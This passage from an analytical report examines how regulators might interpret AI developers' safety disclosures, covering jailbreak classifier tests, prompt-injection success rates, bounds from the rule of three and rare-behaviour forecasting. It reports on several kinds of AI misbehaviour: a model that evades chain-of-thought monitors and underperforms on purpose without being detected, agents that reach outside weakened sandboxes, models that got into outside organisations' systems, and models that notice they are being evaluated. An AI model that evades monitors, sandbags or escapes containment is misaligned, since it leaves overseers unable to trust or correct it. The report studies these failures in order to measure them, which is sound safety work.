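Anthropic now commits to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could roughly double the pace of AI progress. If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. Since April 2026, its policy has also stated that it remains free to pause in other cases.

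Critics disagree about how much this matters. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on for important decisions. Williams and Freund think Anthropic is now more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, but doubt it would ever have paused. The old policy had an escape clause that allowed weaker mitigations if competitors lacked equivalent ones. It also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since that could trigger expensive mitigations or a pause. Williams and Freund prefer an honest policy to a strict one that the company wouldn't follow.

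They are probably right about honesty, and Anthropic kept its existing protections. But an official can no longer infer from the policy that a mitigation planned for a dangerous capability will be running before the model is.

### Preliminary and final reports in nuclear licensing

American nuclear regulation requires both kinds of report at different times. Under the traditional procedure, a company that wants to build a reactor first sends the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a preliminary safety analysis report. The report describes the intended design, analyses how the plant should behave in accidents, and identifies safety features that still need research. The Commission may allow construction to begin before this research is finished if it has reasonable assurance that the company will settle the open safety questions by the time construction ends.

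The company must submit a final safety analysis report before it can operate the reactor. The report covers the finished design and includes the results of the research that the company promised in its preliminary report. The Commission must also find that the company has substantially completed the plant in line with its construction permit.

A newer procedure combines permission to build and permission to operate in one licence, so it relies heavily on inspections of the plant as built. The licence lists tests and acceptance criteria for the completed plant. If the design calls for a pump to deliver a certain flow, for example, the company may have to run the installed pump and measure the flow. The company can't load fuel until the Commission finds that the plant meets all the criteria. Unit 3 of the Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first reactor to receive this finding, in 2022. The year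 before, inspectors had found that builders installed electrical cables there without the separation the design required. A review of the design alone would have missed this construction fault.

A classifier can have a similar fault. It may pass its tests, but engineers might connect it to only some of the products that give customers access to the model, or run it at a more lenient threshold than the one tested. An as-built inspection would check for both problems. The EU Code has no equivalent step, since signatories can release a model without waiting for the AI Office to confirm that its mitigations work as described.

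A final report on a classifier would go out of date much sooner than one on a reactor pump. Reactors take years to build, but developers can retrain a classifier in days, and attackers look for new ways around it.

### When does a wrong statement break the law?

Punishing developers for every missed plan would give them a strong reason to publish none, but excusing every false statement as a change of plan would make a law useless. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) addresses this problem through two separate duties.

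The first is the ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and its management. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they have implemented their frameworks and comply with them. If a developer announces that a classifier screens every biology request, but it screens requests in only one product, the statement is false when the developer makes it. The developer's main defence would be that it acted reasonably and in good faith, which would be hard to maintain if its engineers had reported the gap.

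Suppose instead that the developer announces in March that the classifier will start in June, and then misses the date. The delay alone doesn't make the March statement false. The statement could still be misleading if the developer had already cancelled the project, or if its engineers had put the chance of a June start at 20%. California's Civil Code treats a promise made without intention of keeping it as a form of deceit, and a court would probably read SB 53 similarly. A numerical forecast would make such cases easier to judge, because a court could compare a published forecast of 70% with the developer's internal estimates from the same month.

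SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a plan can become an obligation if it appears in one. If a developer's framework promises to monitor all its internal agents by June and the monitoring is not in place by July, the developer has probably broken the law even if nobody lied, because the good-faith exception covers only statements, not conduct. The developer can avoid this by changing its framework in time. It must publish a material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the statute sets no standard for the justification and does not forbid weaker promises.

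A plan's legal force therefore depends on which document contains it. Anthropic addresses SB 53 through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Roadmap. Missing a Roadmap goal would probably not breach SB 53 unless the compliance framework repeated the goal. Falsely claiming to have met the goal could breach the law, because the claim would be about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk.

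In 2024, before SB 53 became law, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days later than the three-month interval in its policy allowed, and it extended the interval to six months. Under SB 53, if a developer's framework set such an interval, finishing three days late would be a breach. Extending the interval would be lawful, provided the developer published the change with a reason.

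### What would regulators lose with only one kind of report?

Plans describe the protection a developer hopes to have, so regulators who received only plans would not know how well the public is protected today. A developer with an ambitious roadmap could look safer than one with a better classifier and modest plans. Regulators would also have no good way to learn whose forecasts to trust, since that requires comparing forecasts with later results.

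If regulators received only measurements, they would learn how existing mitigations had performed against past attacks, but they could miss that a new capability was likely to arrive before the mitigation meant for it. In its Roadmap of October 2026, for example, Anthropic considers it plausible that its systems could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. It aims to have automated investigations of attacks and much closer monitoring of its internal AI development in place by 1 January 2027, but to broadly strengthen security against theft and sabotage by 1 July.

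Anthropic expects to have met most of its goals by the time such systems exist, and the later date may not matter if the systems take longer to arrive. But if they arrive early, part of the security work could remain unfinished for months. A regulator could see that possibility from the Roadmap's dates, but not from a failure rate measured in October, even an accurate one.

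## What have developers disclosed so far?

Developers have published attack success rates, counts of successful attacks and hours of testing. One company has also published limits on how often a model may answer dangerous questions. Most of these figures describe one test of one version of a mitigation. The design of the test determines whether an official could treat them as failure probabilities, as Anthropic's work on classifiers shows.

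### Anthropic's first classifiers

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described a system with two classifiers, one that reads the user's request and one that reads the model's answer as the model writes it. They trained both on examples that a language model generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. Their main aim was to stop universal jailbreaks that would give non-experts detailed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

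For an automated test, the researchers combined known and new attack techniques into prompts aimed at ten questions about chemical weapons. They discarded prompts that failed even against a model not trained to refuse, and set aside 5,681 that used techniques missing from the classifiers' training data. The success rate was 86% with refusal training alone and fell below 5% with the classifiers running (4.4% according to Anthropic's announcement of the paper).

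The paper gives 95% confidence intervals, which at a rate of 4.4% would extend about half a percentage point either way. These intervals understate the uncertainty because the formula treats the 5,681 prompts as independent, although they share ten questions and a limited stock of techniques, and it can't account for techniques that nobody had thought of yet.

In another test in the same paper, only about 14% of attacks succeeded against a model protected by refusal training alone. This test used a random sample of attacks written by human testers. Even a model with no training to refuse gave a harmful answer to only about 16% of them, probably because testers had often changed the meaning of the question to get it past the classifiers. The test also required a successful answer to have at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer, which was a stricter standard than the automated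 test used. A developer could therefore accurately report that refusal training fails against either 14% or 86% of attacks, depending on the test.

Adding both classifiers cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 14% to 0.5%. That is a relative reduction of about 95%, similar to the fall from 86% to 4.4% in the other test. The two tests used different versions of the classifiers, so the similarity may be partly luck. But relative reductions are probably safer to compare than absolute rates when the sets of attacks differ this much.

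### What human testers found

Sharma and colleagues also invited 405 people to attack an early version, and estimate that 183 actively took part. Participants had to extract answers to ten questions, and Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. It told them how the system was built, and usually let them try again after telling them which answers had counted. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. Under a stricter standard, which required detail similar to an unprotected model's, the most successful participant answered six questions across all their reports.

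The researchers estimate that the testing took 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They calibrated the estimate with participants' own reports of their hours, which they concede may be exaggerated. The interval reflects uncertainty about the amount of testing, not about the failure rate.

The early version also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat service, too much for a usable product. The later version from the automated test raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but the 183 testers never attacked that version. Anthropic had shown strong resistance to human attackers in one system and a tolerable false-alarm rate in another, but a regulator would need both figures for the same system at the same threshold.

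One report at first looked like a universal jailbreak, but the researchers traced it to a programming error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens (word fragments) after the classifier had flagged the answer. They did not count it against the classifiers, which is reasonable when assessing only how well the classifiers work. But the harmful text still reached the user, so an official assessing the whole system should count it as a failure.

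In February 2025 Anthropic let the public attack a version of the system for a week. Four participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The earlier result therefore held for the version and testers involved, but not for the approach in general.

### One success in 198,000 attempts

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It judges each answer together with the request that produced it. A check on the model's internal activity, which uses very little compute, covers all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one "high-risk vulnerability". In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

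The figure of one in 198,000 divides finished attacks by individual queries, so it is not a failure probability of 0.0005%. The 198,000 includes every query that testers submitted, even those they sent while they were still working out an attack. Only one attack met the standard for success, which was to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

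The time the successful tester needed, 30 hours, is more informative. That might be enough to discourage a casual user. But the EU Code asks developers to protect their model weights from ten professionals with several months available, and a task of 30 hours would hardly hinder them.

Cunningham and colleagues call the new system the strongest of the four they compare. It had 0.005 high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries (one in 198,000), down from 0.019 for the previous generation (13 in 695,000). With such small counts, chance could explain much of the difference. If the new system were as weak as the old one, testers would find about 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. If it were only as strong as an intermediate version, which had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, it would do this well by luck nearly half the time. The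 researchers also changed the questions and the payments between some of the tests.

Results for the intermediate version depended heavily on who was attacking. No participant in the bounty programme found an attack that made the model answer every question at the required level of detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. The paper mentions these jailbreaks in a footnote, and the vulnerability rate seems to exclude them.

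### How the rate changes with repeated attempts

Anthropic has also published attack success rates by number of attempts. They concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of its user. VentureBeat reported the figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released in February 2026. (A system card is the document that a developer publishes about a new model's tests and risks.)

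When the agent operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards.

More than a fifth of cases held out for 200 attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have got through in 98% of cases within 20. This gap suggests that some targets are much harder than others. An official who assumed independence and extrapolated from the single-attempt rate would greatly overestimate how often persistent attackers succeed.

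The safeguards prevented a little over a quarter of the breaches at 200 attempts, compared with 95% in the classifier tests. Because the results differ so much between measures that Anthropic added to its models, a single reliability figure for "Anthropic's safeguards" would be meaningless.

### What OpenAI says about monitoring Astra

A monitor's miss rate is harder to measure, because nobody knows how much misbehaviour it missed. Combining monitors in layers adds a further complication. Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI as using a quick filter to pick out conversations on dangerous topics and sending only those to a classifier that needs more compute. The classifier never sees what the filter misses, so its miss rate alone would understate that of the whole system.

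OpenAI's safeguards for agents rely partly on reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that this method has become less reliable. Astra controls its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and could "sometimes" evade OpenAI's internal monitors on certain sabotage tasks.

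The overview gives no miss rate, and "sometimes" could mean 2% or 40%. The full system card, as quoted by the technology news site The Stack, reports "a substantial decrease" in how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning. OpenAI points out that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. They are closer to a worst case than to a forecast of ordinary use.

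The overview's one figure on misbehaviour comes from a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI presents this as evidence of better alignment, and it may well be. But the number of flags depends on both how much the model misbehaves and what share of that misbehaviour the monitor catches, and OpenAI reports in the same document that this share may have fallen.

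Suppose Sol misbehaved 1,000 times and the monitor caught 90% of these incidents, producing 900 flags. If the monitor still caught 90% with Astra, Astra's 450 flags would imply 500 incidents, half as many as Sol's. If it now caught only half, they would imply 900 incidents, a fall of a tenth.

According to Forkast, another news site, the system card reports that monitors that see only a model's actions, without its reasoning, do better on Astra than on Sol. If the flags depended mainly on actions, OpenAI's reading is the stronger one. But Forkast also reports that the testing organisation Apollo Research found signs that Astra was aware of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would elsewhere. OpenAI could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing the share of known misdeeds that its monitors caught for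 each model.

### From sandbox tests to "low" risk

Anthropic's broadest statement about residual risk is a one-word rating. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low". The rating was "very low" until that summer, when Anthropic changed it because incidents in cyber evaluations had made the company less certain. Anthropic has disclosed four incidents in which its models got into outside organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, after the fourth was discovered, Anthropic conducted a wider search of some 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or worse severity. Outsiders cannot tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means that the estimated risk doubled or rose tenfold.

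Anthropic also has figures on how its models behave when containment is weak. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave agents routine tasks inside deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful outside. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. Simple mitigations cut the rate of reaching outside by up to 96%. If a 96% reduction applied to all the models, they would still reach outside in about 1% of runs.

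To get from the test's 1% escape rate to "low", a reader would also need to know how many tasks agents perform, how often a real sandbox has a usable weakness, what agents do once outside, and how often somebody stops them in time. Suppose agents perform a million tasks a month. If one sandbox in 1,000 has a usable weakness, an escape rate of 1% would mean ten escapes a month. If only one in 100,000 does, it would mean about one escape every ten months. The 1% rate may itself be too high, because the researchers designed the scenarios to be tempting.

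Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out the argument behind the rating. The argument rests on a series of claims, many of them expressed as probabilities in words. One claim is that hidden, severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four supporting claims use ratings from "somewhat unlikely" to "unlikely" and draw on past models, experiments with training, the training process itself and tests of the finished model. Another claim is that if such misalignment did exist, mitigations would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

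The structure is useful because a critic can attack each claim separately, but the probability terms are imprecise. If "very unlikely" means 1% and "somewhat likely" means 80%, this route to catastrophe has a probability of 0.2%. If they mean 5% and 60%, which is also a reasonable reading, the probability is 2%, ten times higher. The four supporting claims can turn "somewhat unlikely" into "very unlikely" only if the lines of evidence are reasonably independent, and they are not independent if a model could fool both the tests and the people judging its training.

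On misuse, the system card's executive summary mostly compares models. It describes the cyber safeguards on Opus 5.5 as about as robust as those on Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier model. It also discloses that Anthropic has temporarily chosen a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce false alarms. This disclosure is helpful because any failure rate measured now may be out of date once Anthropic narrows the margin.

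### Limits and capability levels

xAI took a different approach and announced in advance what it would accept. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) set two conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI had developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers under neutral questioning with its answers under pressure to lie.

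The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that xAI had not specified whether the limit of one in 20 applied with or without jailbreaks. The gap between 86% and 4.4% in Anthropic's test suggests that this matters a lot. The limit is also loose. If the chances were independent, a model that only just met the limit would have about a 40% chance of answering at least one of a user's ten restricted questions.

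The dishonesty limit concerns how a model tends to behave, not whether a mitigation works. xAI also did not apply the limit strictly. The company argued that the MASK results of Grok Code Fast 1 raised no serious concern because it had built the model for programming. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that the limit contained no exception for programming models.

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, drops both earlier limits and sets no new numerical ones. It adopts much of the EU Code's vocabulary, including risk tiers, acceptance criteria and a margin of security, and commits xAI to estimating the probability and severity of each risk. The old limits were poor, but outsiders could debate them and ask whether a model met them. Test conditions can also differ from how customers use the product. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026)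 states that customers can run the model as one agent or as several working together, and that xAI tested it as a single agent unless the card says otherwise.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if it had no mitigations. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* applies these levels to a single model. An official can use a finding that a model is below a level to judge how much depends on its mitigations, but not how often those mitigations fail.

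In December 2025, outside assessors scored twelve developers' safety frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Every developer scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance (how much risk it will accept), because thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" with no measurable condition. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. For loss of control, the assessors found that developers typically described open research questions instead of mitigations.

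These scores measure the quality of written frameworks, so a company could score well and run a poor classifier, or the reverse. The low marks on risk tolerances point to the same gap that the House of Commons committee found in Britain, where nothing defines an acceptable level of risk. xAI's limit of one in 20 would not have filled that gap, because it capped the share of questions a model could answer and not the harm those answers might cause.

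### Which figures are failure probabilities?

The table lists the main disclosures that contain numbers. "None given" means that the published summary or press report of the figure does not include that information.

| Disclosure | Quantity measured | Sample size | Threat model | Confidence bound | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, automated test | Attack success rate: 86% without classifiers, under 5% with them | 5,681 prompts on ten questions | Prepared attacks, no live attacker | 95% interval | Anthropic |
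| Sharma and colleagues, human test | Universal jailbreaks found: none | 113 reports from about 183 people | Paid outsiders who knew the design | For hours of effort only | Anthropic, with outside testers |
| Cunningham and colleagues | High-risk vulnerabilities: 0.005 per 1,000 queries | About 198,000 attempts, 1,736 hours | Paid outsiders | None in the main results | Anthropic, with outside testers |
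| Claude Opus 4.6, from VentureBeat | Prompt injection success after 200 attempts: 78.6% without safeguards, 57.1% with them | Up to 200 attempts per case | A persistent attacker who plants instructions | None given | None given; Anthropic published the results |
| O'Rahilly and Kaviani | Share of runs in which the model reached outside: a fifth to a third | None given | The model itself, in a weakened sandbox | None given | Anthropic |
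| OpenAI, Astra simulation | Flags for serious misbehaviour: about half the predecessor's | Over 54,000 tasks | The model itself, on internal coding tasks | None given | OpenAI |
| xAI, limits of 2025 | Highest acceptable answer rate (1 in 20) and dishonesty rate (1 in 2) | None given | Unclear whether it includes jailbreaks | None | xAI, partly on a public test |

The attack success rates from the automated test and from prompt injection come closest to failure probabilities. Each gives the chance that a mitigation fails against a stated kind of attack, one per attempt and the other per series of attempts. Neither gives the chance of failure in ordinary use, where attacks are rarer and attackers choose their own methods. The remaining rows are test scores or, for xAI, pass marks. A count of vulnerabilities, a share of escapes from a weakened sandbox or a ratio of flags can show that one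 version did better than another on the same test, but turning any of them into a failure probability requires further assumptions.

Developers also revise what they have published. OpenAI (2026) keeps a change log in Astra's system card. Less than three weeks after release, it corrected a set of health results because it had misconfigured the test. It also updated some of its alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists an October 2026 update to the card for Gemini 4 Argon. Open corrections are a good sign, but a regulator who copies a figure from one of these documents should record the date and the test version with it.

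## How can a failure rate be estimated from tests?

If testers attack a mitigation 500 times and get past it 75 times, the natural estimate of its failure probability is 75/500, or 15%. Statisticians call this the binomial estimate because the number of successful attacks follows a binomial distribution when all attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Another 500 attempts would probably give a slightly different number. The 95% confidence interval, here about 12% to 18%, shows how far chance alone could have moved the estimate.

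A regulator will care most about the upper end, because underestimating a failure rate is more dangerous than overestimating it. The 95% upper confidence bound is the failure probability at which testers would see a result this good, or better, only 5% of the time. It is easiest to calculate when no attack succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

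*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Under this "rule of three", 300 attempts without a success give a bound of 1%, and 3,000 give a bound of 0.1%. One success raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, and two raise it to about 6.3/*n*.

The chance that the true rate lies below the bound also depends on how plausible low rates seemed before the test, so it need not be 95%. The bound itself varies with the method used to calculate it. For no errors in 100 cases, FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* gives an upper limit of 3.7% instead of 3%, because it uses a two-sided interval and a different formula. Both figures are legitimate, but an official comparing two developers' bounds should check that they used the same method.

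### FAR.AI's 1,000 random attacks

The rule suits FAR.AI's July 2026 test well because software chose many of the attacks at random. The software assembled 1,000 attacks from 67 techniques and ran them against four models. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the 72 harmful requests in any of five domains, ranging from chemical weapons to cyberattacks. The search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

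For Grok, the estimated rate is 6.3%, with a 95% interval from about 5% to 8%. For Claude and GPT, the upper bound from the rule of three is about 0.3%. These are rates per attack, and a successful attack is one that someone could reuse on most requests in a domain. A 0.3% rate of universal jailbreaks is therefore much worse than a 0.3% miss rate on individual requests.

If the true rate were at the 0.3% bound, another 1,000 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one success, because the bound is defined as the rate at which all 1,000 would fail only 5% of the time. A test with no successes therefore can't rule out that an attacker who repeated the same search would succeed. FAR.AI puts the number of possible combinations at over 100 million, and 0.3% of 100 million is 300,000 working attacks.

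The bound also holds only for attacks sampled the way FAR.AI sampled its own. FAR.AI spread its attacks evenly over 23 basic strategies, or about 43 attacks each. For a single strategy, 43 failed attempts give a looser bound of about 7% on its success rate. The test would have had about an 11% chance of missing a strategy that worked 5% of the time.

The results also depend on an automated judge, which decided whether each attack had succeeded. When FAR.AI compared its verdicts with those of human reviewers, the judge had missed 23.6% of true jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the other responses. If it missed the same share for every attack, an attack would need to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third, so even an attack that always worked would score about 67%, below the 75% mark. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because an earlier round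 with expert attacks found ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3. But finding no successes in biology is still weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the judge missed 11%.

FAR.AI also asked each model 360 harmful questions with no attack, repeating each question ten times. Claude Fable 5 never gave a harmful answer. Ten repetitions of one question are not ten independent trials, so the safer calculation uses the 360 questions. It gives an upper bound of 0.8% on the chance that a question draws a harmful answer at least once in ten tries. Counting all 3,600 answers as independent trials would give a bound of 0.08%.

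The same caution applies to attacks that resemble one another. If 1,000 attacks were 50 ideas with 20 minor variations each, and the variations of each idea always succeeded or failed together, the test would contain only 50 independent trials and the bound would be 6%.

### Why the 500 expert attacks don't fit the formula

FAR.AI ran another 500 attacks that one experienced tester had put together by hand. Of these, 385 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 were for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol again withstood all 500. Dividing 3 by 500 would give a bound of 0.6%, but it isn't clear what that figure would describe.

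A confidence bound extends a result from a random sample to the population it came from. The random attacks came from a defined population, the set of valid combinations. The tester chose the expert attacks from experience, reusing techniques that had worked well and leaving out those that seemed weak. Their closest equivalent to a population would be "attacks that this person would have written that month", and another expert's attacks might do better or worse. The expert attacks also share many components, so they are less independent than the random ones.

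Even without a valid bound, the expert result is probably more reassuring for Claude and GPT. The expert attacks succeeded 12 times as often as the random ones against Grok and 26 times as often against Gemini, so a mitigation that stops all 500 has passed a harder test. FAR.AI found that the two methods exposed the same weak points, but experts exploited them more effectively. A developer should report such a result as 500 unsuccessful attacks by one skilled person, without a percentage.

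### Attackers who learn

Even a perfectly random test produces a fixed failure rate, but a real attacker can study each refusal and improve. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. If that chance stays the same, the attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the attacker learns from each failure and multiplies the next attempt's chance by 1.05, the probability is about 93%. A test that measured only the first attempt could not distinguish these two attackers.

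The *AI Security Leaderboard* deliberately leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which it describes as powerful but often more complex and expensive. Government testers do use these attacks. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes what the AI Security Institute's attack team did when an unnamed model refused a request for a dangerous recipe. The team's algorithm sent the model thousands of automated questions and prompts until it answered.

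A developer can capture some of this by reporting the attack success rate within a stated number of attempts and letting testers adapt between attempts. The testing company Gray Swan reports how often hidden instructions compromised an agent within 15 attacks. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the results ranged from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia. If the attacks were independent, these figures would correspond to about 0.16% and 17% per attack, so a reader who didn't know about the 15 attempts would greatly overestimate how often a single attack succeeds.

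### What does it cost to get past a mitigation?

Another response is to measure the effort needed to circumvent a mitigation, including the failed attempts that taught the testers something. FAR.AI measures this effort in dollars. Using its random search, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and more than $14,200 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

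The smaller figures are averages. FAR.AI divided its spending on each model by the number of jailbreaks it found, so 63 jailbreaks at $58 each means it spent about $3,700 in total. The $14,200 figure is a lower bound. FAR.AI had no successes to divide by, so it used the rule of three to calculate what an attacker would spend on average if successes were as common as the test results allow. A longer test without a success would raise this bound even if the mitigations stayed the same, so the bound can't distinguish a mitigation that costs $15,000 to beat from one that costs $15 million.

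The average cost of breaking a mitigation also doesn't show how often attackers succeed early by luck. If that average is $14,200 and every attempt is equally likely to succeed, an attacker with a third of that amount, about $4,700, would still have a roughly 28% chance of success.

The estimate depends heavily on how it is calculated. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a cost of $24 for cyber jailbreaks of Grok 4.5, but the technical report also gives estimates of $206 and $954 for the same model and domain. The $206 estimate is for an attacker who wants one jailbreak, tries each candidate on eight requests, and then tests the promising ones on about 100 more to check that they work reliably. It also adjusts for near-duplicates, because a model with ten versions of one weakness is harder to break than a model with ten separate weaknesses. The $954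 estimate is for an attacker who skips the eight-request test. FAR.AI notes that such choices change the costs but not the ranking of the models.

All these costs cover only queries and assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. Someone without it would have to build or find similar tools. However, the announcement calls the headline costs optimistic, because an expert who learns from each result could probably find many more ways in.

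The AI Security Institute measures jailbreaking effort in hours of expert work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. Computer Weekly reported in December 2025 that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, although the Institute could get past the safeguards of every system it tested. In May 2026, The Star reported that the Institute's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

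The number of hours testers need to break a safeguard is easier to understand than a failure rate per attempt, and it includes the time they spend learning. But it depends on who the testers are and what they ask for. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, the head of the Institute's attack team, gives times of about ten minutes for some types of request and between 30 minutes and five hours for different developers' models. A developer that reported only the time for its most heavily protected domain would look much stronger than one that reported an average.

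A single time also gives only a rough estimate of the average. If the chance of success is the same in every hour of work, one success after six hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the true average of about 1.6 to 240 hours. Under the same assumption, two equally strong mitigations would give times that differ by a factor of 40 or more in about 5% of comparisons. The Institute's 40-fold difference is therefore probably real even if it rests on one success for each model, but a fourfold difference could easily be due to chance. Results from several teams working separately on the same mitigation would narrow these ranges considerably.

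Finding an attack may take far more effort than reusing it. If an expert spends 30 hours on a universal jailbreak and publishes it, the next user may need only a few minutes. The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which covers cyber misuse, accounts for this by scoring ease of discovery and ease of deployment separately, each from zero to three. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the Forum was still collecting comments on the draft and advised against relying on it in the meantime.

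### Forecasting failures too rare for a test

Developers can run thousands of test queries before release, but users may send billions a day afterwards, so a failure too rare to appear in testing could still happen regularly. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, presents a way to estimate such failures in advance.

An ordinary test gives the model each query once and records whether the answer was harmful. Jones and colleagues instead estimated each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. A query that the model refuses 499 times out of 500 has an elicitation probability of about 0.2%. An ordinary test would almost always record that query as safe, but its elicitation probability measures the small risk of failure.

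The forecast depends on the highest of these probabilities, because the riskiest queries usually account for most of the danger. The researchers first convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises. They then take the ten highest scores from the test and plot them against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. If the points lie close to a straight line, the researchers extend it to much smaller shares. To forecast the riskiest query among 100,000, for instance, they use the line to find the score that one query in 100,000 should reach and convert it back into a probability.

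Jones and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect a straight line. For many kinds of random quantity, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows one of three types of distribution. They assume that the scores lead to one of these, the Gumbel distribution, for which the line is approximately straight at the high end.

Suppose, for example, that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability *p* of at least 0.01% and one in 1,000 has at least 0.1%. The value of −ln *p* then falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If the trend follows a straight line, it falls by another quarter with every further tenfold increase in queries.

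| Number of queries | −ln *p* | Highest elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% | Test |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 million | 2.91 | 5.4% | Forecast |

If the developer had sampled one answer to each of the 1,000 test queries, it would probably have found nothing harmful. The forecast suggests that someone sending 100,000 such queries would find one that produces a harmful answer in about one of every 50 attempts.

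The same line also gives the share of queries above any chosen threshold and the aggregate risk. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful answer when the model responds once to each query. It can be high even if no single query is dangerous. With an average elicitation probability of one in 100,000, it reaches 99% after 500,000 queries.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts from small subsets of the queries and compared them with the larger sets. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all settings, forecasts were that close 72% of the time. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases,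 compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

Across all settings, the average forecast error was 1.7 on a logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. If 72% of those forecasts were within a factor of ten, the others must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Many of these errors concerned probabilities too small to matter, since the average absolute error was below two percentage points. But a regulator can't use a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 to tell a one-in-a-thousand risk from a one-in-a-million risk.

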